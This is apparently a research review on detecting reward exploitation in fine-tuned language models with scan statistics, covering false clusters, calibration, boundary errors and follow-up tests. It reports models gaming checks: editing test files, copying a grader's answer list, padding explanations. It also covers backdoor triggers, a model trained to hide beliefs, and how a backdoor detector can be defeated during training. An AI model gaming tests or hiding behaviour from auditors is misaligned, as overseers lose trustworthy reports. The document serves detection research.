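To test the first claim, the auditor can scan whole responses from harmless fine-tunes, keeping the tokens in order, and record each response's highest score. The last claim takes the most resources to test, because ten thousand responses from one harmless model show precisely how that model behaves, but not how much another training run would differ from it.

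### How correlation creates false clusters

The problem can be serious in disease data. Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, simulated cases in the counties of New Mexico with no true clusters. They added a small random term to the logarithm of each county's risk, with similar terms for nearby counties. They ran the usual scan, which assumes independent Poisson counts, on 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting.

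A correct test would give p-values of 0.01 or less in about 1% of the data sets. The share was about 80% at the highest variance, and 7% even when the random term had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which changes a county's risk by about 1%. False alarms also occurred when the random terms were independent between counties, because the counts still varied more than a Poisson model allows. Very strong correlation between counties reduced false alarms, because risk then rose or fell across the whole state and no region stood out.

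Their remedy keeps the scan but changes the simulation:

1. Find a period or area where the ordinary scan reports no clusters.
2. Use it to estimate how much risk varies and how far the correlation extends.
3. Simulate data with that variation and correlation, and record the highest score from each simulation.
4. Compare the real highest score with these, and repeat from step 2 if the set of clusters has changed.

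When Loh and Zhu left out age, sex and race, the ordinary scan found a cluster of seven counties in the New Mexico brain cancer data, with a p-value of 0.009. They estimated the correlation from 1973 to 1982 and used it in the new simulation, which gave a p-value of 0.25 for 1983 to 1991. For chickenpox in France, the ordinary scan found significant clusters in 109 of 117 four-week periods, and the modified scan found them in two.

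Some of the other 107 may have been real. Chickenpox is contagious, so outbreaks are one reason neighboring regions are similar. A null hypothesis that includes this similarity treats ordinary outbreaks as background, so the test detects only extreme ones. An auditor of a fine-tuned model also has to choose what correlation to treat as background. If cheating made divergence rise in long runs, estimating the correlation from the suspect model would make those runs look ordinary. It is safer to estimate it from harmless fine-tunes.

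The remedy also depends on how accurately the correlation is estimated. The false alarm rate stayed above the nominal rate when Loh and Zhu estimated the range of the correlation from 32 counties, but came very close to it when they used the true values.

Another option is to remove the correlation before scanning. *Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019) shows that a scan with a spatial autoregressive model, in which each place's value depends on its neighbors' values, is equivalent to an ordinary scan of adjusted data. For tokens, the simplest version subtracts $\rho$ times the previous score from each score and divides by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With $\rho = 0.5$, a run of 20 tokens that each score 2 becomes one token at 2.31 followed by 19 at 1.15, and the run's interval score falls from 8.9 to 5.4. A reader who doesn't know about this effect might mistake the first token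 for the place where the models differ most.

Correlation also distorts how many clusters a method reports. Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026), in *Fast localization of anomalous patches in spatial data under dependence*, introduce SPLADE, which searches grids using a block search similar to WISER's. Its threshold accounts for correlation by using the long-run variance, which is the variance at one position plus the covariances between that position and all the others.

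They compared it with DCART, which assumes independent data, on simulated 256-by-256 grids with three true patches. These are the results for the strongest signal tested:

| Correlation parameter | Patches reported by DCART, average | Patches reported by SPLADE, average | Runs in which SPLADE reported three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 99% |
| 0.40 | 5.26 | 3.00 | 100% |
| 0.80 | 28.12 | 3.21 | 80% |

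With the highest correlation, DCART reported about 28 or 29 patches however strong the signal was, so most of them were noise. SPLADE avoided this by requiring stronger evidence, which made it miss weak patches. With the same correlation and the weakest signal, it reported an average of 0.1 patches when there were three.

### Rounding errors that look like training

Two copies of the same model can give slightly different probabilities. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first and then 256 gives 258. A model performs billions of such operations, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

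In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In a reinforcement learning experiment, the software that generated responses and the software that trained on them used the same weights, but the KL divergence between them stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. It fell to zero when the researchers made both do the arithmetic the same way.

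That is less than a tenth of the average divergence that Prasad and colleagues measured after training a model to correct its false claims. But a scan looks for the highest values, and the spikes could produce a false cluster. Numerical noise also isn't spread evenly. Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and rounding shifts the difference between their logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The resulting KL divergence is about

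$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2.$$

For the same shift, this is about 25 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Rounding errors therefore tend to show up where the model is uncertain. RLVR also makes most of its changes there, so location won't distinguish rounding errors from the effects of training.

The company can measure this noise by comparing the reference model with itself. If it runs the policy on one system and the reference on another, it should run the reference on both, with the same text and number format and under typical server load. Any cluster in that comparison is false. The company should also avoid taking the policy's probabilities from training logs and computing the reference's later with different software, because the log ratios would then include the difference between the two systems.

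### Calibrating on real data with nothing to find

An auditor can run the scan on real data that should contain no cluster, instead of modeling every source of correlation and noise. Neill did this with the emergency visits and sales records used to compare the 12 scans. With a 5% threshold and no added outbreaks, the Poisson scans flagged 4.6% to 7.1% of days in the emergency data. In the three sets of sales data, all the scans flagged too many days, from 11% to 57%.

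A stricter p-value threshold doesn't fully solve this. In data on cough and cold medicine, one expectation-based Poisson scan took an average of 6.4 days to detect an added outbreak when it used p-values from 100 simulations, and 4.2 days when it used a score threshold taken from real days. Both methods gave one false alarm per month. Many ordinary days had the lowest p-value that 100 simulations allow, so even a large outbreak couldn't rank above them. Running 1,000 simulations only reduced the average to 6.2 days.

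Neill recommends calibrating on at least a full year of data, so that the history includes holidays and every season. For fine-tuned models, the equivalent is a set of harmless training runs that covers the ordinary variation in data, learning rate and length of training. Runs that differ only in their random seed would not cover this variation.

Brain imaging studies have had false clusters too. In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson randomly split resting brain scans of 499 healthy people into groups and tested for differences between the groups, where none should exist. The most common software packages could report false clusters in up to 70% of analyses, instead of the intended 5%. One cause was that brain activity is correlated over longer distances than the software assumed. A permutation test that reassigned whole scans between the groups kept the rate close to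 5%, because it preserved the correlations within each scan.

The closest such test on fine-tuned language models looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". With the phrase, they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method tries to find the phrase without running the suspect model, by measuring how strongly the change in the early layers' weights acts on each token in the vocabulary (49,152 tokens for one model).

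The raw measurements are nearly useless because they mostly reflect the model that all the fine-tunes started from. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the tokens' scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes the same score $\sigma(k)$ for each token $k$ in pairs of clean fine-tunes, and standardizes the suspect's score with their mean and standard deviation:

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu_{\text{clean}}(k)}{s_{\text{clean}}(k)}.$$

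In all three cases tested with both standardized and raw scores, only the standardized scores ranked part of the trigger first. On designs built after the method was fixed, the method succeeded with all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of model. Like a scan, it takes each token's highest score over several layers. It does the same for the clean pairs, so the comparison accounts for the search across layers.

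Five clean models, plus one as a reference, were enough here. With so few models, some tokens will have a tiny standard deviation by chance, so the method raises every standard deviation below the 20th percentile to that level. A similar rule would help with token divergence. Suppose five harmless models have divergences of 0.010, 0.011, 0.010, 0.010 and 0.011 nats at some position, and the policy has 0.015. The policy is 8.4 standard deviations above the mean, but with a minimum standard deviation of 0.004, it would be 1.2 above.

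The study also shows how a mismatched baseline causes false alarms. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded the detection threshold when the statistic ignored differences in the overall size of the weight changes. Rescaling each model's changes to the typical size removed both false alarms, and the method still detected every backdoor in that test. Similarly, an auditor of token divergence could check whether a policy diverges more overall before looking for places where it stands out.

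Some layers score much higher than others even in clean models, so Khilar tried dividing each layer's scores by that layer's highest clean score. With this correction, the method found only three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. The layers that changed most in clean training also had the strongest trace of the trigger, so the correction removed that trace along with the noise. Dividing divergence by its variability in harmless fine-tunes could similarly hide cheating if models learn to cheat at the same uncertain positions that ordinary training changes.

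The method examines weights, not output probabilities, and the trigger experiments used models with at most about 0.5 billion parameters. The location it finds may not be the cause of the backdoor. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method examines, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A developer who knows the method can also defeat it by penalizing the score during training, without weakening the backdoor.

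If harmless fine-tunes are unavailable, the auditor can estimate the null distribution from the audited data. The center and spread of most of the results then define what is ordinary, an approach the statistician Bradley Efron calls the empirical null. If the standardized scores of 100 prompt groups have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, a group with a score of 4 is only two standard deviations from the mean. The method assumes that at most about 10% of groups are truly unusual, and it can't detect cheating that has spread to most groups.

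### Why a real cluster can have the wrong borders

A significant highest score shows that a cluster exists somewhere, but the region that produced the score can still have the wrong borders. In an interval scan, suppose $m$ tokens have a total score of $S$. Adding the next token, with score $z$, raises the interval's score if

$$z > S\left(\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{m}} - 1\right) \approx \frac{S}{2m}.$$

The scan adds a neighboring token to a cluster whenever that token scores more than about half the cluster's average. For a cluster of ten tokens that average 2, the threshold is about 0.98. If ordinary tokens' scores follow a standard normal distribution, one exceeds this threshold by chance about 16% of the time. If the ten tokens average 1, the threshold falls to 0.49 and the chance rises to about 31%. The scan can also leave out a token at the edge of a real cluster if that token scores low.

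In theory, the typical error in locating each end of a single interval is proportional to $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the average rise per token. Bonnerjee and colleagues obtain the same rate for sequences with correlated noise. The error is therefore about 16 times as large for a rise of half a standard deviation as for a rise of two standard deviations, and scanning a longer response does not reduce it.

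Errors of location are larger when the scan can't represent the shape of the cluster. Tango and Takahashi (2005), in *A flexibly shaped spatial scan statistic for detecting clusters*, placed small clusters on a map of 113 regions around Tokyo. Risk was three times the normal level inside each cluster. They compared Kulldorff's circular scan with a flexible one that can join neighboring regions in many shapes, using 1,000 simulations for each cluster:

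| True cluster | Scan | Significant result | Exact cluster found | Regions missed, average | Regions wrongly included, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 regions, circular | Circular | 98.0% | 73.8% | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| 3 regions, circular | Flexible | 96.4% | 14.2% | 0.11 | 2.95 |
| 4 regions, first irregular shape | Circular | 97.2% | 0% | 0.74 | 2.53 |
| 4 regions, first irregular shape | Flexible | 97.9% | 12.7% | 0.10 | 2.55 |
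| 4 regions, second irregular shape | Circular | 80.1% | 0% | 1.74 | 3.15 |
| 4 regions, second irregular shape | Flexible | 89.0% | 13.8% | 0.49 | 2.24 |
| 5 regions, long and narrow | Circular | 57.6% | 0% | 2.77 | 1.71 |
| 5 regions, long and narrow | Flexible | 67.3% | 24.2% | 1.77 | 1.09 |

The averages count a run with no significant result as missing every region. For the first irregular cluster, both scans rejected the null hypothesis in at least about 97% of runs, but the circular scan never found the exact cluster and the flexible scan found it in about one run in eight. A method's power to detect a cluster is therefore a poor measure of how well it draws the borders.

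A higher score doesn't mean better borders. In one simulated data set with four affected regions, the circular scan reported two of them, with a score of 20.1. The flexible scan reported all four and one extra, with a score of 29.7. A third method, which could connect regions over a wide area, scored highest at 31.8 but reported 15 regions, the maximum it was allowed. When Tango and Takahashi raised the limit to 20, it reported 20. One of the extra regions had a single case where 0.045 were expected.

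All three results had a p-value of 0.001. A scan over sets of prompt attributes has even more freedom to make this error, and the limits or penalties that restrict it could also exclude the true region.

### What a significant region does establish

A scan can support a limited claim about location. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold so that, when every token is ordinary, there is a 5% chance that at least one interval exceeds it. A real cluster leaves fewer intervals made up entirely of ordinary tokens. If the scores of those intervals behave as they would without the cluster, the chance that any of them exceeds the threshold is still at most 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that every interval above the threshold contains at least one token with raised divergence.

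The most informative intervals are the minimal significant regions, which exceed the threshold but contain no smaller interval that does. In the earlier example with twelve scores, only tokens 3 to 6 (3.30) and tokens 4 to 6 (3.64) exceed the threshold of about 3.2, so the minimal region is tokens 4 to 6. At least one of those three tokens has raised divergence, but the test doesn't show that all three do, or that tokens outside the region are ordinary. If several minimal regions don't overlap, each must contain a different raised token, so the number of these regions is a lower limit on the number of raised tokens.

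This argument requires a fixed outside expectation. With Kulldorff's statistic, a group with ordinary divergence can look high if divergence elsewhere is unusually low.

Neuroscientists have debated how much they can infer about an effect's location from a related method, the cluster-based permutation test. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) state their conclusion in their title, *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect latency or location*. MEG and EEG record brain activity at many sensors over time. The test compares two conditions at each sensor and time point, joins neighboring points that pass an initial threshold, and adds up their scores. It then compares the largest sum with the largest sums found after shuffling the condition labels.

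The null hypothesis is that the two conditions have the same distribution everywhere. Rejecting it shows that they differ somewhere, but the test does not control the error rate for the cluster's start, end or position, which depend partly on the initial threshold. In the twelve-score example, a threshold of 2 makes tokens 4 and 6 two separate clusters, while a threshold of 1.5 joins them into one cluster with token 5. A cluster from token 40 to token 75 in such a test therefore does not show that the policy begins to diverge at token 40.

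To make a claim about a particular moment, the auditor should name it beforehand. If earlier work suggests that cheating begins in the first sentence about a failing test, the auditor can measure divergence in that sentence alone, and a significant result supports a claim about it. A region found by the scan can be tested the same way on fresh prompts. A significant result then shows only that the region's overall divergence is raised, and its borders may still be wrong.

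### Measuring errors of location

To learn how far off its borders tend to be, the company could add artificial rises to the divergence of harmless fine-tunes, run the scan and compare the reported regions with the true ones. Suppose it raises tokens 40 to 59 and the scan reports tokens 45 to 74. The scan has missed five tokens and wrongly included 15. The two regions share 15 tokens and together cover 35. The Jaccard distance is the share of the covered tokens that belong to only one region:

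$$d_J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cup B| - |A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{35-15}{35} \approx 0.57.$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for regions that don't overlap. The accuracy score in the WISER experiments was 1 minus this distance.

When there are several clusters, Bonnerjee and colleagues report a normalized Hausdorff distance. They match each true region with the closest reported one and each reported region with the closest true one, counting the background as a region, and take the largest Jaccard distance among these matches. They also report the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the true and reported maps agree on whether a pair of positions belongs together. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. A single small false cluster can push the Hausdorff distance close to 1 even if every other border is perfect, but it hardly changes the adjusted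 Rand index if the response is mostly background.

A single number also doesn't show whether a scan missed part of a cluster or included too much. Tango and Takahashi add up the missed and wrongly included regions, giving missed regions more weight if missing them does more harm. For the first irregular cluster in the table, the total was 2.6 for the flexible scan and 3.3 for the circular scan with equal weights, and 2.7 and 4.0 when missed regions counted double. The company can read 15 extra tokens in a few seconds, but leaving Java tasks out of a cluster could allow the cheating there to continue. It should therefore choose a scan that misses little, even if the scan often reports too much.

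## What separates reward exploitation from a change of format?

Even when a scan finds the correct boundaries of a cluster, and harmless fine-tunes show nothing similar there, the company in the invented example still can't tell whether its policy is exploiting the reward there or has only changed its format. The cluster's position doesn't settle this, because neither reward exploitation nor a change of format is defined by where it occurs.

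### What each term claims

Reward exploitation occurs when a behavior raises the proxy reward without advancing the intended goal, so an auditor has to measure both to identify it. In a formatting artifact, the policy's answer, claims and actions are the same as the reference's, and only the presentation differs. An auditor can check this by comparing the responses, without measuring reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This holds over all stochastic policies only if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every proxy can therefore be exploited, so an auditor has to find out whether a particular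 policy does so.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) supplies a threshold by comparing the policy with a base policy, which here would be the reference. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on what the base policy does. It is hackable if optimizing it gives less true reward than the base policy earned, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as

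$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected true reward, and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that maximizes the proxy $\tilde r$.

A total can hide exploitation, though. Suppose the reference writes correct programs for 50 of 100 tasks and passes the tests on those 50. The policy writes 55 correct programs and passes 10 more tasks by editing the tests. Its true reward has risen from 50 to 55, so it stays above the threshold, but 10 of its 65 passes are false. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, that real improvement and growing exploitation coexist as the proxy reward rises. The criterion works better when applied to one behavior at a time, by comparing the policy with the same policy when it can't use that behavior. Without the edits, the policy would still write 55 correct programs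 but would pass only those 55 tasks, so the edits raise its reward by 10 without producing any more correct programs.

### Four cases

| Change | Substance | Proxy reward | Goal | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer moves into a box that the checker reads | Same | Rises | Same | Formatting artifact |
| Bullet lists that an LLM judge prefers | Same | Rises | Same | Both |
| An edited test file | Different | Rises | Same or worse | Reward exploitation |
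| Longer answers that are also better | Different | Rises | Rises | Neither |

The box and the bullet lists match in every column except the last. Both meet the literal criterion for exploitation, since the reward rises and performance on the goal doesn't change. They differ in whether the extra reward is deserved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward. With both scores on a scale from 0 to 1, a correct answer that the checker can't find has a gap of 1, and moving it into the box closes the gap. A failing program starts with no gap, and editing the tests takes it to −1. So to count as exploitation, a change must also leave the reward higher than performance on the goal warrants.

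A change in answer format can account for much of the measured gain from training. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared the base model Qwen2.5-7B with an RLVR version of it on 500 multiple-choice science questions. Asked about a runner's speed, the base model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s," while the trained model put the letter B in a box. The measured gain was 30.6 percentage points when the scoring program read only the box, but 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated outside the box. Both programs scored finished models, but a training reward based only on the box would reinforce the same change in format.

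A new format can also lower a score. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained on three reward models boxed every answer and scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems whose instructions asked for a different marker. The paper calls this format hacking, but the score may be zero only because the checker couldn't detect answers without the expected marker. It doesn't show that the answers were wrong or that boxing them had raised the training reward.

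With bullet lists, the flaw is in the reward itself. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with lists, headings or bold text) and one in plain prose. Four of the judges chose markdown more often than prose, by 40 to 76 percentage points. Two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, so better readability probably explains little of the judges' preference.

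Very little data can create such a bias. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model whose training data wrongly favored bold text in 0.7% of pairs and lists in 1.4%. The trained model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. A policy trained on that reward could get a higher reward by adding bullets to the same answers. That change would be both a formatting artifact and reward exploitation. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that some LLM judges accept a bare symbol or a stock opening phrase as correct, and that a policy trained on such a judge can even learn to write that instead of solving the problem.

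The edited test file is the clearest case, and it is reward exploitation even if performance on the intended goal doesn't get worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in RLVR checkers, distinguishes a plateau, where the true reward stalls while the proxy rises, from divergence, where the true reward falls. The *Countdown-Code* experiments produced both. After SFT on data with a little cheating, two of six models began to cheat and their true reward collapsed. Without that SFT, two of eight learned to cheat and their true reward stalled.

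A policy that learns to write longer answers may be improving, or it may be exploiting a judge that favors length. When Soumik cut answers short, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of pairs. When the longer version only added padding, three judges still favored it, one was nearly neutral and one leaned toward the shorter version.

### The argument from location

It would be much cheaper to skip these comparisons and classify a cluster by its position. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

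1. Formatting changes sit at template boundaries, such as the start of a response, the code fence or the answer box.
2. Exploitation sits in the content between the boundaries.
3. Therefore, a cluster at a boundary is a formatting artifact, and a cluster in the content is exploitation.

Many formatting changes occur at boundaries, but lists and bold text can run through a whole answer. Changes at boundaries can also affect more than format. The first few tokens can determine whether a model refuses a harmful request, and where it stops determines whether its answer is complete. In a coding agent, the name of the file to edit may come right after the special token that opens a tool call, so a choice of file that leads to cheating would look like a template difference.

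Exploitation can also involve the format of a response. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a category for exploits of the program that parses a model's output, such as a file with just enough structure to pass a shallow format check but none of the required information. The survey that defines the proxy gap also counts both formatting exploits and rewritten tests as reward hacking.

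Even if formatting changes usually sit at boundaries and exploits usually sit in the content, a cluster in the content may still be unlikely to be exploitation. Suppose 90% of formatting changes sit at boundaries, 90% of exploits sit in the content, and a policy has 50 formatting changes for every exploit. The content then holds 5 formatting changes for every 0.9 exploits, so only about 15% of the clusters there are exploitation. Real improvements change the content too, which lowers the share further. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) similarly cautions that symptoms such as sensitivity to prompt format can motivate a test of the mechanism but don't identify it.

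Location still helps an auditor choose what to read and where to intervene. An engineer can closely read the 50 highest-scoring passages, but not ten thousand responses. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) show how much an auditor can learn from such a shortlist. They studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. They ran it and the original model on unrelated text, listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, and counted how often each token appeared in these lists.

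The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate," for example, matched the belief that reward models favor recipes containing it. The count pools all positions, so it shows which words to investigate but not where the behavior occurs. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit, to find leads.

### Four follow-up tests

Once a scan has selected a cluster, four tests can help explain it. Each explanation predicts different results:

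| Test | Harmless change of format | Format that earns undeserved reward | Exploitation in the content | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalize the format and grade again | Any gain in reward disappears | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Use the reference model's tokens in the cluster | Goal score stays the same | Reward falls, goal score doesn't | Reward falls, goal score doesn't | Both fall |
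| Close the loophole | New format remains | Gain in reward disappears | Gain in reward disappears | Both gains remain |
| Measure the goal independently | Reward matches the goal score | Reward exceeds the goal score | Reward exceeds the goal score | Both rise |

Normalizing the format and measuring the goal would together separate all four explanations if both worked perfectly. Replacing tokens shows whether the cluster causes the effect, and closing a loophole shows whether the behavior depends on it.

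### Normalize the format and grade again

The company could give every code block the same label, strip the markdown and put each final answer in one standard place, then grade both models' responses again. Lyu got the same effect without rewriting anything, by grading stored responses with a second program that treats both models alike. If $g_{\text{rep}}$ is the gain that the original grader reports and $g_{\text{fix}}$ is the gain under the second one, the share due to format is

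$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}.$$

For the science questions, this share is (30.6 − 9.8)/30.6, or 68%. Over three multiple-choice benchmarks and four pairs of 7B models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, a share of 82%, or 77% when LLM readers replaced the second program. For a 32B model trained with DAPO, the share was only 2.1%, because the base model already boxed nearly all its answers when asked to.

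The second grader can be wrong too. On the same science responses, another program that also recognized answers the base model had written on their own line found a gain of only 1.0 point. In a pilot with a Llama model, the second grader reported a loss of 19 points after training moved answers away from the places it searches. An auditor should check how often the grader finds an answer in each model's responses. Normalizing can also destroy substance, as stripping the indentation from Python code would.

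### Let the reference choose the located tokens

This test is the reverse token swap from the math experiments, except that the reference supplies only the tokens inside one cluster.

Suppose the policy passes the tests on 60 of 100 hard tasks but writes only 40 correct programs. If the reference supplies the file name instead, and the policy then passes 42 tasks with 41 correct programs, the policy's own choice of file was earning reward for incorrect programs. If the reference supplies the old fence label and the numbers stay near 60 and 40, the new label is a harmless change of format. If a replacement lowers both numbers to 25, the replaced cluster contains something the policy needs to solve the tasks.

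A result of no change is harder to interpret, because the policy might accept the program file and then open the test file fifty tokens later. The company should therefore check whether the behavior has returned elsewhere. It also needs a control with the same number of replacements at other positions.

### Close the loophole

Thaman gave multi-step jobs, such as cleaning data and searching logs, to 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The jobs had honest solutions, but the models could also take shortcuts such as reading the grader's files, editing the checking code or inventing intermediate results. A grader outside the models' workspace recomputed the correct output to measure success. Thaman used a separate set of rules to search the activity logs for exploits.

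Thaman then hardened the environment in four ways, separately and together:

| Condition | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| No hardening | 6.5% |
| Randomized file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Access to fewer files | 4.1% |
| Stricter parsing and protected grading files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the four changes cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, to 0.8%. The success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so most runs that could no longer use an exploit must have either succeeded without it or been failing anyway. If the changes had worked independently, about 1.3% of runs would still have contained an exploit. The lower observed rate suggests that they blocked largely different exploits.

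Part of the fall is automatic, because a model can't read a file that has been removed. The rates are also lower bounds, since the rules may miss new kinds of exploit. Of the 50 flagged runs that Thaman checked by hand, 3 were false alarms. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models on harder versions of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%. The company should therefore run this test on its hardest tasks.

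One run shows why we need to state the goal precisely. OpenAI's o3 had to find certain ID numbers in a large log, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found the grader's list of those numbers and copied it in two steps. The benchmark counts the run as both correct and an exploit. The shortcut served the goal if the goal is a correct list, but not if it is a model that can search logs when nobody has prepared the answer. When o3 couldn't access the grader's list, it solved the task honestly.

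Thaman tested finished models. Researchers can learn what training taught a model by closing the loophole and training again, as Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their puzzles ask for a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains carrying red cars go east." A lenient checker also accepts a bare list of the eastbound trains. A stricter checker renames the trains and cars and checks the same answer again, so a list of the original names fails while a real rule still passes.

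Two copies of a model were trained with different checkers but were otherwise the same. A growing gap opened between the two scores with the lenient checker, while the gap stayed near zero with the strict one. Among finished models, GPT-5 sometimes wrote a list of specific cars in the syntax of a general rule, so the answer had the right form but did not state a general rule. For the company, the counterpart to the strict-checker copy is the harmless baseline trained with the test files locked.

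### Measure the goal independently

In most tasks nobody can compute the true reward exactly, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where they could. They trained a 4B model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked an action. Each decision depended on at most ten features, so they could compute every minimal set of reasons that determined it. One proxy reward checked only whether the cited reasons were sufficient, so it did not penalize extra ones.

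After training, that proxy was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model was citing about eight features per explanation, in one case where only three mattered. Its word counts stayed normal, so checking length would not have revealed the padding. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. Some flawed rewards did no harm, including one that couldn't distinguish certain related features, so a flaw in the reward isn't enough to show exploitation.

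When no exact score exists, other judges can be used instead. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and science questions, using an LLM verifier to check answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the same criteria. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

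But judges who use the training rubric also miss whatever it omits. Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The company's independent measure should therefore include tests withheld from the policy and written from the specification by people who didn't write the training tests.

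## What have experiments found when they tried to tell the two apart?

Researchers have tested parts of this problem on models whose exploitation they planted, provoked or could check exactly. The size of the difference between two models was a poor guide to exploitation. Looking at where the models differed exposed some exploits but missed others. The content of the difference was more informative but harder to measure.

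### How far the policy has moved

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), a forum study, tests whether one can detect that a policy exploits its reward from records of another policy's behavior. In Wordle, a player guesses a hidden word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right position, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong position. The author limited Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 156 words, few enough to compute the probability of every guess exactly.

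The goal was to solve games quickly, but the proxy reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones. A policy counted as an exploiter if its proxy score rose and its goal score fell relative to the model that all the policies started from. The subtlest exploiter's proxy score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, while its goal score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. It solved 64.5% of 200 games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but needed more guesses, so it would have looked like an improvement to anyone who tracked only the share of solved games.

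The records came from 2,000 games by a benign policy that made a random guess 15% of the time. Each game gets an importance weight, which is its probability under the audited policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the guess at turn $t$ and $h_t$ is the game so far. The logarithm of $w$ is the summed log ratio from earlier sections, with guesses in place of tokens. If the policies are similar, the weights are all near 1. If they differ a lot, a few games carry nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size falls. As a share of the $N$ logged games, its usual formula is

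$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The last column of this table gives the share of a policy's guesses that the logging policy would make almost only by random exploration:

| Audited policy | Effective sample size | Share of guesses the logging policy almost never makes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, slightly different training settings | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Trained on the proxy, but not exploiting it | 0.48 | 0.02 |
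| Much better player | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Worse player, lower proxy score | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Higher proxy score, goal score unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Mild exploiter | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Severe exploiter | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Subtle exploiter | 0.00 | 0.15 |

All three exploiters had an effective sample size of 0.00. The much better player was also below the preset threshold of 0.05, while the worse player was above it, so an alarm triggered by distance would have flagged the better player and missed the worse one.

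The author then compared the subtle exploiter with a benign policy at about the same distance. With the benign policy's sampling temperature lowered to 0.80, the variance of its importance weights was 0.84 times the exploiter's. The lower temperature also made the policy play better, with a goal score of 0.347, compared with 0.256 for the logging policy.

The comparison used six diagnostics: effective sample size, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight in the top 1% of games, the largest weight, the variance, and the estimated proxy score. The first three separated the two policies perfectly across 20 subsets of the records. However, any two policies differ in many ways, so the author had set a stricter test. A diagnostic's correlation with the gap between the proxy and goal scores had to exceed its correlation with the variance of the weights by 0.15. None of the six passed. Effective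 sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

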